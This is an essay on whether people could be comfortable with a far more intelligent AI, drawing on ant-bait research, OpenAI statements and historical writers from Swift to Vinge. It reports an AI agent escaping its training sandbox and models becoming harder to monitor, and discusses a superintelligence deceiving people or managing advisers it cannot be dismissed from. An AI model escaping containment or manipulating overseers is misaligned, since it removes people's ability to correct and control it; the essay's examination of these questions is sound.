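# Whether people can be comfortable with an intelligence far above their own

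## What being outsmarted means, and what comfort with it would be

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every intellectual field. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now plan for its arrival, which raises the question of whether people could be comfortable with something so much more intelligent than they are. Discussions of this question often use insects as a comparison. A person can outsmart an ant with hardly any thought and without the ant ever knowing, and on one view a superintelligence would have the same relation to people.

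Whether people can feel comfortable with a far more intelligent agent is a matter of human psychology. This question is easily confused with whether their comfort would be justified, which depends on what the agent wants and can do, and the two may well have different answers.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Bostrom (1998), who described it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A chess program that no human can beat doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would consist of (a computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious.

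He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do what no single person can, but in his view they are not intellects, and at many tasks they do much worse than one human brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. People may already live quite happily among things cleverer than themselves, such as corporations and research institutes. The exclusion matters because those bodies consist of people, so ease with them is weak evidence about ease with a single mind that outdoes everyone around it at everything.

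Outsmarting someone means getting your way against them by predicting them better than they predict you. This requires a conflict of aims, so a good teacher does not outsmart her pupils by knowing more than they do. It also requires prediction, so someone who accidentally steps on an ant has not outsmarted it. The winner need not be more intelligent overall, since a pickpocket can outsmart a professor. People outsmart their equals every day, but a superintelligence could, for the first time, outsmart anyone in any field if its aims conflicted with theirs.

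### The ant and the bait

Ant bait is a nearly pure example of being outsmarted. A householder leaves out sugar water mixed with a little boric acid. A worker ant finds it, drinks, and recruits other workers. According to UC IPM, the University of California's pest-management programme, the workers carry small portions back to the nest and pass them mouth to mouth to other workers, the larvae and the queens. Sharing food this way normally serves a colony very well, since what one ant finds soon reaches all of them. The bait works because the ants share, since an ant that kept the sugar to itself would poison only itself.

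The poison therefore has to be slow. According to UC IPM, prepackaged bait stations usually contain 5.4% borate. They kill foragers in the house but work less well against a large infestation, because the foragers die before they can carry the poison back to the colony. A solution of 0.5 to 1.0% does more damage to the colony because it leaves the ants' behaviour intact long enough for people to exploit it, though it may take several days to a week to show results.

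The taste of boric acid does not warn ants that something is wrong. In *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens (2024) put drops of liquid beside the trails of Argentine ants on a university campus in Buenos Aires and counted how many of the ants that touched a drop went on to drink. They found that 98.4% drank plain sugar water and 97.8% drank sugar water with 3% boric acid. When the researchers added bitter quinine instead, only 15.7% drank, so these ants can refuse a drop that tastes bad. The poisoned ants also generally don't die quickly enough to alert others at the bait. In a laboratory test, only 7 of 120 ants that had access to the poison died within six hours.

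Even an ant with a perfect sense of taste would miss the most important parts of the plan, because it has no way to represent the person who wants a kitchen without ants or the manufacturer who has studied how ants share food. It dies without learning that it lost, because it never knew there was a contest.

That last claim needs qualifying, because colonies do react. Zanola and colleagues also set up two small bridges leading off the same trail, one to plain sugar water and one to bait. Traffic towards the bait fell by 43% after three hours and by 79% after six, while the bridge to the plain sugar, about seven metres away, stayed busy. The ants had abandoned the place, rather than died or eaten their fill, and in several trials they formed a detour around it. Nobody yet knows how they do this. The researchers think it likely that ants that feel ill come to avoid the area where they last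 fed, and that some signal spreads the avoidance to others.

An ant colony can learn that a spot is dangerous, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it learns it has an opponent. The opponent can also learn about the colony. Zanola and colleagues advise pest controllers to get as much poison as possible into the nest within the first two hours, and suggest changing the bait and moving it after three hours so that the ants mistake it for a new food source.

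The cleverer side does not always get what it wants. People can easily outsmart an ant but still struggle to get rid of ants. UC Riverside (2026) warns that baiting may kill most of the workers but miss the queen, in which case the relief is temporary and a new brood invades. Zanola and colleagues cite a figure that about two thirds of attempts to eradicate invasive ants have failed.

### What people have that ants lack

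An ant cannot feel uneasy about its place below human beings, whatever else it may feel, because that unease requires comparing its own kind with another and thinking about what might follow. People can make this comparison in advance. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

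Seeing a superior agent coming makes the distress possible, but it also lets people, unlike ants, refuse to build the agent, delay it, or set terms.

But the foreknowledge is only general. A club chess player can be sure that a grandmaster will beat her and have no idea which move will do it. Similarly, people might know that a superintelligence could outsmart them and still be unable to see it happen in a given case. Their feelings would therefore be a poor guide to whether it had happened. The ants in Buenos Aires drank the poisoned sugar about as readily as the plain sugar. If a superintelligence deceived people equally well, they too would feel fine, so widespread calm after its arrival would be about as likely under a thorough deception as under a good outcome.

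### Losing, depending and being managed

People already deal with agents who surpass them in one respect or another, and the terms of the dealing make a great difference.

Consider the club player again, this time playing the grandmaster. She can't follow his plans and she will lose. But she knows his goal and agreed to the rules, and the loss does no harm outside the game, which she can leave behind when it ends.

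A man with a heart condition who follows his cardiologist's advice has more at stake. He cannot check the reasoning, and a mistake could kill him. He can still ask for a second opinion, refuse the treatment or find another doctor. To use this power, he must be able to dismiss the cardiologist and to tell when he should, and he can gradually lose either ability.

AI developers still stand in roughly this relation to their systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was training it. OpenAI was able to stop, though by its own account "at a real competitive cost", and the power to dismiss a system is worth little if competition keeps developers from using it. It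 is also getting harder to tell when to stop. According to NDTV Profit's summary, OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

In the third case, someone is managed by an agent whose moves he cannot follow and whom he cannot dismiss. The ant at the bait is one example. A toddler with loving parents is another, which shows that the case does not require ill will. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement Altman published with the company's president, Greg Brockman, applies the point to AI. It says that even with perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that has the aims people want it to have, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*).

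These cases involve two different losses. *Loss of rank* means no longer being the most intelligent kind of being. *Loss of control* means no longer deciding what happens to oneself or to one's society. The chess player and the heart patient show what loss of rank alone would be like, although neither has actually suffered it, since the grandmaster and the cardiologist are human too. If machines took over both roles in every field, humanity would have lost its rank but could still be running its own affairs. Life under management that people cannot follow is loss of control. The two losses would probably arrive together if a superintelligence did the managing, but they can also occur separately. A prisoner, for example, has lost control to guards who may be no cleverer than he is. A person might bear one loss easily and find the other intolerable.

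The patient's situation could turn into the toddler's without anyone noticing. An adviser that predicted its clients well enough might ensure that they never wanted to dismiss it, even though they formally kept the right to. Much of the disagreement about whether people could live safely with a superintelligence is about whether they would still be able to dismiss an adviser that far above them. Optimists can point out that people, unlike the ants in a householder's home, build the more intelligent system and can check it at each step before going further. OpenAI's proposal relies on such checks. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards suffice. As Constantin notes, however, the company has not said where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers keep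 to it, or what would happen if one did not.

### Comfort, approval and trust

*Comfort* here means a settled absence of distress about being surpassed. Someone who has never thought about being surpassed is untroubled, but not comfortable in this sense. Comfort is a feeling, whereas approval is a judgement that something is good or ought to happen, and trust is a readiness to rely on an agent when something is at stake. People often have all three together, so they are easy to confuse.

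Comfort is different from approval and trust, as three imaginary passengers on a flight illustrate. The first is glad that aeroplanes exist and would put her children on this one without hesitation, but she has gripped the armrest since take-off. She approves of flying and trusts the aeroplane, but she isn't comfortable. The second is comfortable enough to sleep, although he disapproves of flying so strongly that he votes for severe restrictions on it. The third doesn't trust the airline, which he believes cuts corners, but he is comfortable because he decided years ago that worrying wouldn't make him any safer.

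If a mechanic has overlooked a crack in one of the engines, the sleeping man feels exactly as he did before, but the facts no longer support his calm. The woman at the window can't feel calm, even if the engines are sound and the facts would support it. *Justified comfort* is comfort supported by the facts about the superior agent's aims and power. Someone has to check those facts to find out whether a person's comfort is justified, because the person's own feelings can't show it.

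People can be comfortable with a more intelligent agent because its aims are good or because its power over them is limited. The grandmaster's aim is opposed to the club player's, but she can still relax because all she can lose is a game. The heart patient relies partly on his doctor's goodwill and partly on his freedom to leave. A person managed by a superintelligence would have only its aims to rely on, and it is hard to check an agent's aims without being able to follow its moves. Comfort with loss of control therefore needs a great deal of support, whereas comfort with loss of rank needs fairly little, so long as people really do keep control.

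Altman asked about what people are comfortable with, while the thresholds and safeguards in OpenAI's proposal concern whether that comfort would be justified. People could get used to a system whose safeguards had failed, or continue to dread one whose safeguards were sound.

### AI in early December 2026

In early December 2026 the strongest AI systems surpass experts in some fields and disappoint in others. The newest include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, all noted in the 19 November issue of Zvi's newsletter, *AI #195*. Their clearest lead is in mathematics, where Claude and an Anthropic mathematician produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi finds AI systems "remarkably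 bad" at writing in *AI #196*, and in *AI #197* he judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but took steps back on many forms of usefulness. These are one experienced user's judgments, not measurements. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, attributes the remaining gaps to "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence, as quoted in Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). Wang may be biased, since he runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name. The people closest to the technology disagree about whether superintelligence is already here. Wang thinks it is close, while Elon Musk has already credited the Riemann proof to "super intelligence", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), and OpenAI writes of it as something still ahead. No system is generally recognized as a superintelligence,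 and a proof in number theory would not be enough to meet Bostrom's definition, which also requires general wisdom and social skills.

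## Superior beings and thinking machines in earlier thought, 1726 to 1993

People imagined minds far above their own long before anyone could try to build one. Eighteenth-century writers gave such minds to giants, angels and the inhabitants of other planets. From 1863, writers more often imagined the superior being as a machine.

None of these writers had met a superior mind, so their books are poor evidence of how people would feel around one. They are more useful for the reasons they give, and the attitudes they describe are mostly humility, shame, denial or welcome. Sigmund Freud did appeal to history, arguing that science had already humiliated humanity three times, and later writers have treated those humiliations as a precedent for thinking machines.

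### Humility before giants and the inhabitants of Saturn

In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), an English ship's surgeon spends two years in Brobdingnag, where the people are about sixty feet tall. The king at first takes Gulliver for clockwork. After learning that Gulliver can talk and reason, he laughs that such "diminutive insects" should have titles, houses and quarrels of their own.

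Gulliver answers the king's joke about size by saying that reason doesn't grow with the body, and that bees and ants have a reputation for more industry and skill than many larger animals. The king begins to think better of him and asks for an account of English government. Gulliver gives it over five long audiences while the king takes notes. In the sixth, the king asks whether a stranger with money can buy votes, who the country's creditors are, and why a free people at peace needs a standing army. He concludes only after this questioning that most of Gulliver's countrymen are "the most pernicious race of little odious vermin" ever to crawl on the earth. Gulliver later offers him the recipe for gunpowder, and the king, horrified, says he would rather lose half his kingdom than know it.

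The king of Brobdingnag calls people vermin because of what they do, and he bases this judgment on the account of Gulliver, who was trying to flatter them. The king is more decent than Gulliver and has better sense about politics, but he is not a superintelligence, and Gulliver finds the learning of Brobdingnag "very defective". Swift's case for humility would therefore hold even if nothing more intelligent than people existed.

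Swift also describes how Gulliver's feelings change. His horror at the giants wears off within months, and he comes to feel that he would have laughed at English lords and ladies just as the giants laughed at him. But he can't bear to look in a mirror, and when he gets home he takes his own family for pygmies. He seems to have got used to being small by adopting the giants' view of small people. He adjusts to his lower rank but never to captivity and the loss of control it brings. Although the king and queen treat him with great kindness, he would rather die than leave children for the giants to keep "in cages like tame canary birds". Gulliver is only one character, invented for a satire, so his reactions are limited evidence of how real people would feel.

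In Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, even the giants of Brobdingnag feel small. Gulliver reads an old treatise there whose author laments how feeble giants have become compared with the larger giants of former ages. If Swift is right about this habit of mind, people can feel diminished without meeting anything bigger than themselves.

In his poem *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), Alexander Pope imagined superior beings with a better opinion of humanity. In *Epistle II* they watch a mortal "unfold all Nature's law" and show Newton to one another "as we show an ape". They admire him as people admire a clever animal. Pope adds that Newton, who found rules for the motion of comets, could not describe a single movement of his own mind. He advises anyone who studies nature to be guided by modesty and give up pride.

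The advice rests on a doctrine about rank. Pope's summary of the first epistle calls man "a being suited to his place and rank in the Creation". This doctrine draws on the great chain of being, the ancient idea that creatures form an unbroken scale from God down to nothing, with every step occupied. If every step must be occupied, having someone above you is neither an injury nor a sign of failure. Pope took these ideas from others. A modern chapter, also titled *An Essay on Man*, describes the poem as a collection of Enlightenment ideas and singles out the chain as one that its believers had inherited rather than drawn from experience.

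Pope's consolation works only for readers who believe that someone wise and good assigned the ranks. A machine more intelligent than people would outrank them because a company had built it. A believer could perhaps still see the machine as part of Providence, but the poem doesn't show that everything ranked above people must be.

The young Immanuel Kant took up Pope's lines in his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) and tried to work out where the superior beings live. He argued that matter is lighter and finer the farther it lies from the sun, and that thought depends on the body that carries it. He concluded that the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn must think faster and more clearly than people, and those of Venus and Mercury more sluggishly. He found support in Jupiter's ten-hour day, which would hardly give a human being time to sleep, dress and eat, but would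 let a nimbler creature fit in a full day's work. The physics is wrong, and Allison, in *Kant's Conception of Freedom*, treats this part of the book as a conjectural appendix that rests on the chain of being.

Kant wrote that the thought of superior beings on other planets "provokes the jealousy of human beings", and that a glance at the lower planets "brings content and calms them again". Many people console themselves by looking at those below them, but this doesn't change what is above them. Kant also offers a harsher remedy. He retells a satire about lice on a beggar's head, who take the head for an immense globe and themselves for the masterpiece of creation, until one of them discovers a nobleman's head. Kant thought that most people live much as the louse does, and that nature was not made for the sake of either, though both have a place in it.

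Kant became more cautious with age. *Kant's Aliens* (Clark, 2026) discusses a passage near the end of his late *Anthropology* in which he calls the character of the human species an insoluble problem, because solving it would require comparing two species of rational beings and experience offers only one. By the same standard, nobody in Kant's time could have known how comfortable people would be with a superior being.

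Voltaire's *Micromégas* (1752) makes fun of the superior beings as well. A giant from the star Sirius, 120,000 feet tall, visits the earth with a smaller companion from Saturn. The Saturnian feels around and declares the planet uninhabited. When the two spot a ship full of philosophers through a microscope, the Saturnian sees them talking and thinks they are mating. The philosophers measure both giants by trigonometry and correctly state the distance to the moon and the weight of air. They start to contradict one another only when Micromégas asks what the soul is. Then a theologian announces that the giants, their worlds and their suns exist only for mankind, and the visitors nearly fall over laughing.

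Voltaire thinks people can rely on what they have measured, even when they are measuring a giant, and should be modest about the rest. But in his story, the giant's good intentions nearly lead him to exterminate everybody. When Micromégas hears how many people die in wars over a patch of mud, he is so indignant that he wants to take three steps and crush everyone. A philosopher talks him out of it by pointing out that the killers are ruining themselves quickly enough.

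All these writers' readers found it easy to be humble, because the superior beings either lived far away or went home, and nobody had to share a country with one.

### Butler's horses and dogs

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler imagined the superior being as a machine made by people. The piece was a letter to the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler told readers that his ideas might "humble our pride". He observed that machines were developing far faster than animals and plants ever had, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, quotes his conclusion that we "are ourselves creating our own successors".

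Butler then made life under these successors sound appealing. In the letter, as printed in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, man becomes to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He continues to exist, even improves, and is probably better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in his present wild state. Butler expects the machines to be kind because people, on the whole, treat their own animals kindly and give them whatever experience shows to be best for them. He adds that machines would depend on people to breed and mend them, much as people depend on their livestock.

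The argument is obviously flawed, because people also eat their livestock, a practice Butler claims has made the animals happier overall. Being needed is also an unreliable protection. Horses were secure while people needed them for ploughing and haulage, but their numbers fell steeply once engines could do the work. Butler probably wanted his readers to notice that the argument was flawed, because the letter ends by calling for a war to the death against every machine.

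Nine years later, in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave almost the same words to an opponent of machines. The people of an imaginary country have destroyed most of their machinery, and the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them. Its author repeats the prediction about horses and dogs and is alarmed that "many seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". He doesn't deny that domesticated people might be better off, but he finds the arrangement shameful and fears that comfortable people won't resist it.

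Butler gave this author a weakness too. The man says that the idea of a superior successor horrifies him as much as the idea that his remote ancestors were not human would. Readers in 1872 knew that many naturalists had come to accept nonhuman ancestry. Horror had not been evidence against that ancestry, and by the same reasoning it would not be evidence against superior machines. It could still be a reason to stop building them, as the Erewhonians did.

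### Denial and shame

Alan Turing was a British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computers. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler's novel *Erewhon* describes.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed a series of objections to the claim that a machine could think. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was roughly that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing wrote that few people put it so openly, but he thought it affected most people who considered the matter, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected intellectuals to feel it most strongly, since they value thinking more than others do and tend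 to base human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection needed refuting. He said consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing was right that hoping machines cannot think is not a reason to believe it, but the hope doesn't count against the belief either. Someone who dreads thinking machines may have a good argument that they are impossible, and that argument needs an answer whatever the person's motives. Turing accepted this in practice, as he spent much of the paper answering other objections on their merits.

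Turing's BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, addresses the question of comfort more directly. He said that if machines could think, they might think more intelligently than people do. People would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Gulliver got used to his rank but couldn't stand captivity, whereas Turing expected people to suffer from the comparison even if they stayed free and in control.

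Turing had no evidence for this beyond his sense of how people think. He said that pigs or rats might in theory supersede humanity one day, but that people don't worry about it because they have lived beside these animals for so long without seeing them get much cleverer. On this account, people are upset by how near the danger seems, and Turing thought that machines were a much nearer danger than rats. He said that speakers on the subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that they claim no machine could ever imitate. He declined to offer any such comfort, because he didn't believe that such limits existed.

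The German philosopher Günther Anders described a man who admitted that machines were superior to him and was ashamed. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Man*, 1956), Anders recalls visiting an exhibition of new technology in California in 1942 with a friend he calls T. When one of the machines started to work, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent, and hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed by how clumsy they were beside such perfect devices. Anders called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave people fire in Greek myth, and defined it as shame at the quality of things people have made. He thought it came from having been born rather than manufactured. Engineers plan a machine and can improve or replace its parts, but each person has only one body, produced by an old and haphazard process.

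The only evidence is T.'s posture, and he may just have been bored or cold. It is also odd to feel ashamed in front of something that cannot see you. But the machines at the exhibition had little or no intelligence, so if Anders read his friend correctly, people could feel outclassed by a machine without believing that it has a mind. Proof that machines don't really think would then do little to relieve them.

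The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about both a man who refuses to be surpassed and a machine that loses interest in people. In his story *Lymphater's Formula* (1961), the scientist Lymphater begins by studying ants, which puzzle him because they can cope with surroundings they have had no chance to learn about. He ends by building a being that knows things without learning them. He learns from it that humanity was only a step in evolution towards it. The being bears people no ill will, but Lymphater destroys it, although he expects somebody else to find the formula eventually.

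*Golem XIV*, which Lem published in its full form in 1981, consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer that the American military has built for strategic planning. Golem finds strategy uninteresting and prefers to tell its human audience about the accidental origin and narrow limits of the human mind. One day it stops talking. Golem is indifferent to people and has no wish to rule them, keep them as pets or kill them. Its listeners have to bear this indifference, which Butler's discussion of horses and dogs doesn't address.

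### Welcome, with and without conditions

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. By an ultraintelligent machine he meant much the same as Bostrom's superintelligence. Good argued that because it would surpass people at designing machines, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

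Good welcomed this outcome on one condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People would then be relying on the machine's own advice about controlling it, and they could not easily check whether that advice was sound. Good later lost his confidence. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in a 1998 autobiographical note Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

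Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, and he said, without attaching conditions, that he was rooting for the machines. The comparison is the same as Butler's, apparently without the irony. But Shannon was a playful man who built juggling machines, and it would be unwise to read a philosophy into the remark.

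In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described future robots as humanity's offspring. People would benefit from their work for a time, and then, like grown children, the robots would leave to seek their fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought very little need be lost. The comparison explains how someone could be happy to be surpassed, since many parents hope their children will do better than they did. Some advocates of AI as humanity's successor still rely on this comparison.

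The comparison with parents and children leaves out a good deal, however. Parents will die whether or not their children outshine them, and they usually have some reason to think that their children care about them and share some of their values. The people whom Moravec's robots would replace need not be dying, and a robot doesn't acquire its makers' values by descending from them. For those who did not want to fade away, Moravec speculated that a surgeon could transfer a person's mind into a computer piece by piece, which would let people keep up with the robots. He called the procedure transmigration, proposing as engineering what Turing had joked about less than forty years earlier.

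In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He complained that Good had not followed his own argument to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. (Stephen Hawking later made a similar comparison with ants, and Stuart Russell with gorillas.) Vinge preferred a future in which people use computers to enlarge their own intelligence, so that at least some of them take part in what follows.

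Vinge also wrote that, for all his optimism about technology, he would be "more comfortable" if he were looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Turing had said much the same about pigs and rats. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, which counts against his timetable but not against his account of how it feels to be close to such events.

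### Freud's three blows to human pride

If people have already recovered from several losses of rank, they may well recover from meeting a superior intelligence. The usual list of such losses comes from Freud's *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920), the English version of a 1917 essay. Freud wanted to explain why so many people disliked psychoanalysis. He wrote that the difficulty was "affective" rather than intellectual. The theory offended people, and they understood it badly because they had no sympathy for it. He counted this as the third blow of its kind. Copernicus had removed the earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin had made human beings relatives of the animals. According to Freud, psychoanalysis then showed that unconscious processes govern much of mental life, so the ego is not master in its own house. He thought this third blow probably hurt most.

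The series flatters Freud by putting him beside Copernicus and Darwin. His colleague Karl Abraham pointed this out at once, and Freud conceded that it gave that impression. The series also lets Freud treat disagreement as a symptom of wounded pride, although some critics of psychoanalysis objected because they thought the evidence was weak.

The American historian Bruce Mazlish extended the series to machines. In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1967) he argued that each of Freud's three thinkers had closed a supposed gap between human beings and the rest of nature, and that one gap remained, between people and their machines. He blamed people's pride in this last gap for much of their distrust of technology, and believed they would have to give up that pride to live in harmony with an industrial world. But accepting that brains and machines work on the same principles need not make anyone comfortable.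 If a mechanism can think, a better mechanism can think better, so people who accept Mazlish's argument have more reason to expect a superior machine.

Historians have objected most strongly to the story that Copernicus dethroned humanity. In medieval cosmology the centre of the universe was its lowest point, where heavy and corruptible matter collected, and perfection lay outward in the heavens. Arthur Lovejoy noted in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) that the exact centre was hell, which made the medieval universe "diabolocentric". Dennis Danielson argued in *The Great Copernican Cliché* (2001) that the story of dethronement came later, and that early Copernicans could regard the earth's move among the planets as a promotion. Galileo, for example, welcomed the conclusion that the earth was not where the world's refuse collected.

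Some people in the seventeenth century found the new astronomy disturbing. John Donne wrote in 1611 that the new philosophy "calls all in doubt", and Pascal's *Pensées* describes the terror of infinite space. Both men were worried about disorder and emptiness rather than the loss of a place of honour. However serious this distress was, it did not last everywhere. In 1755 Kant published a book that fully accepted Copernican astronomy and discussed many beings superior to humans, and in it he wrote that the starry sky on a clear night gives pleasure to noble souls.

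Darwin's theory is better evidence for Freud's claim, since many Victorians plainly disliked being related to apes. But many of them accepted the theory only in a softened form. The historian Peter Bowler argued in *The Non-Darwinian Revolution* (1988) that most early evolutionists read it as a story of progress towards a goal, which left humanity at the top. Darwin himself wrote at the end of *The Descent of Man* (1871) that people might be excused some pride at having risen to the summit of the organic scale. Others never accepted the theory, and a large minority of Americans still tell pollsters that God created human beings in their present form. People who believe in evolution today seem, on the whole, untroubled by it. Some of that calm must come from having faced the facts, but reinterpretation and denial have helped, and it is hard to say how much calm would remain without them.

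Freud gave another reason for doubt in the same essay, where he observed that children feel no great distance between themselves and animals and aren't surprised when the animals in fairy tales talk. They learn to look down on other species as they grow up. If that is right, the sense of rank that Darwin injured is partly learned, and children who grow up with superior machines might never develop the pride that makes older people uncomfortable.

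Even if people had fully recovered from every earlier blow to human pride, it would be hard to apply that record to a superintelligence, because Copernicus and Darwin changed people's beliefs about arrangements that had existed all along. Accepting that the earth moves did not change who governed the country or what grew in the fields. A superior machine would be new, and it could act on people, respond to what they did about it, and keep improving after they had got used to the previous version. The unconscious is the closest of Freud's three cases, since it does steer a person towards ends that she doesn't see, but it has always been part of her, and whatever happens to her happens to it too.

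The history of the blows therefore bears on loss of rank, and hardly at all on loss of control. It also leaves out a consolation that earlier generations had. Human beings worked out that the earth moves and how species arise, so people could take pride in the discoveries while giving up the flattering beliefs. Pope's superior beings admired Newton for the same kind of achievement. If a machine makes the discoveries itself, people can take pride only in having built it. Moravec felt that pride in advance, while Anders's friend apparently did not feel it at all.

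## Whether a more intelligent being would have the right to rule people

A person could accept that a machine is more intelligent than she is and still object to taking orders from it. The opponent of machines in Butler's *Erewhon* objects to their rule even if it would leave people better off. Whether he is right depends partly on whether greater intelligence would give the machines a right to rule. If it would, people who resisted them would resemble rebels against a lawful government; otherwise, the machines would be usurpers even if they were kind and competent.

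A more intelligent being might claim the right to rule people by arguing that it matters more than they do, so their interests must give way to its own, or that it knows better what they should do. These two claims are independent. Parents matter no more than their children, but they may still decide when the children go to bed. Most people think that humans matter more than geese without thinking that geese owe humans obedience.

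### Nozick's visitors from another galaxy

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand in the same relation to people as people usually think they do to animals, and whether those beings would then be justified in using people for their own ends. He came to the question through a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", under which an animal may be harmed whenever the harm brings others a greater benefit, but a person may not be sacrificed for the benefit of others. Nozick thought this too hard on animals, and noticed that it leaves room for a moral status between that of animals and that of people.

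If a being has this middle status, its equals may not sacrifice it for their own sake, but its superiors may. People assume that they have a higher status and that nobody may sacrifice them for anything. Nozick pointed out that they might be wrong and would have had no way of noticing. Until a superior being appears, the two statuses forbid the same acts. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others under either status. Moral experience so far therefore gives people hardly any evidence that a superior being would have to spare them.

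Nozick then imagined a harder case, in which visitors pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that human psychologists can identify, and then go through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to people, but they report that, having matured morally, they see that they may sacrifice people for their own well-being. Nozick remarked that a later stage is not always a higher one, since senility also comes after other stages. But he admitted that people who know they can be wrong would find it hard to dismiss the visitors' opinion. People could neither check the claim nor refute it, and the visitors' intelligence would not help them decide, because an intelligent liar could make the same claim.

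Nozick doubted that intelligence itself could settle the matter. He asked why a being's cleverness should be a reason for others to limit what they do to it, and whether still cleverer beings would have "the right not to limit themselves with regard to us". He conjectured that people are protected instead by their ability to shape a whole life according to some conception of how they want to live, an ability he connected with the meaning of life. He left large gaps in this proposal and listed several, such as why it should be wrong to destroy a meaningful life. The proposal would also protect people from a superintelligence only if a modest plan for a life counts as much as a magnificent one.

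Nozick had an answer to Butler's suggestion that people's livestock are happier overall for being kept and eaten. He imagined a couple who have an extra child in order to eat it at age three, and who point out that it would otherwise never have lived. Nobody would accept this excuse, because a person who exists has claims even against those who created her in order to violate those claims. A superintelligence that bred people for its own purposes and gave them pleasant lives could not justify treating them however it liked by saying that they had gained on balance.

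### One threshold or an endless scale

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that people who became far more intelligent through drugs or genetic engineering would not gain a higher moral status. In his view, everyone who has the capacities that make someone a person, chiefly the ability to act on reasons and to answer for what they do, has the same full status, and further ability adds nothing to it. People already treat one another this way, at least officially, so a Nobel laureate has no better claim to a donated kidney than a hospital porter.

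The rival assumption is that moral status rises with a being's capacities and has no upper limit. Both assumptions have consequences for insects as well as for people, and the householder with the ant bait would face them if she tried to justify using it.

On the threshold view, she can say that ants can't act on reasons or answer for what they do, so they lack the status that would make it wrong to kill them to keep a kitchen clean. If they can suffer, she may still owe them something, perhaps a quicker poison, because a threshold for full status doesn't settle how much the beings below it count. A superintelligence could not use the same argument against her, because she would remain above the threshold however intelligent it became.

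Someone who ranks beings on a scale of status might say that she may poison ants because she stands so far above them. A superintelligence equally far above her could then say the same about poisoning her. To avoid this, she has to give up her justification or find a different one. She could argue, for instance, that a being low on the scale can still have strong protection. A being that makes plans and dreads death might have a claim not to die for somebody else's convenience, even if another being had a claim ten times as strong. The scale would then rank beings for cases where their interests conflict, without implying that those lower down may be killed for trifles.

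The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point about Nozick's visitors in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). People who eat meat may justify it by how little animals understand, rather than by how much less animals understand than people do. If so, meat eaters can consistently object to visitors who want to eat people.

The threshold view is suspiciously convenient, since the beings who drew the line put it just below themselves. In *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), Speaking of Research, a group that supports experiments on animals, considers whether a more advanced species called Gorgons might experiment on people. It answers that a moral Gorgon civilization would not do this to another moral species, because all moral agents are equal. This reasoning lets people experiment on monkeys while protecting people from the same treatment. It could still be correct, but it needs an argument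 that doesn't depend on who benefits.

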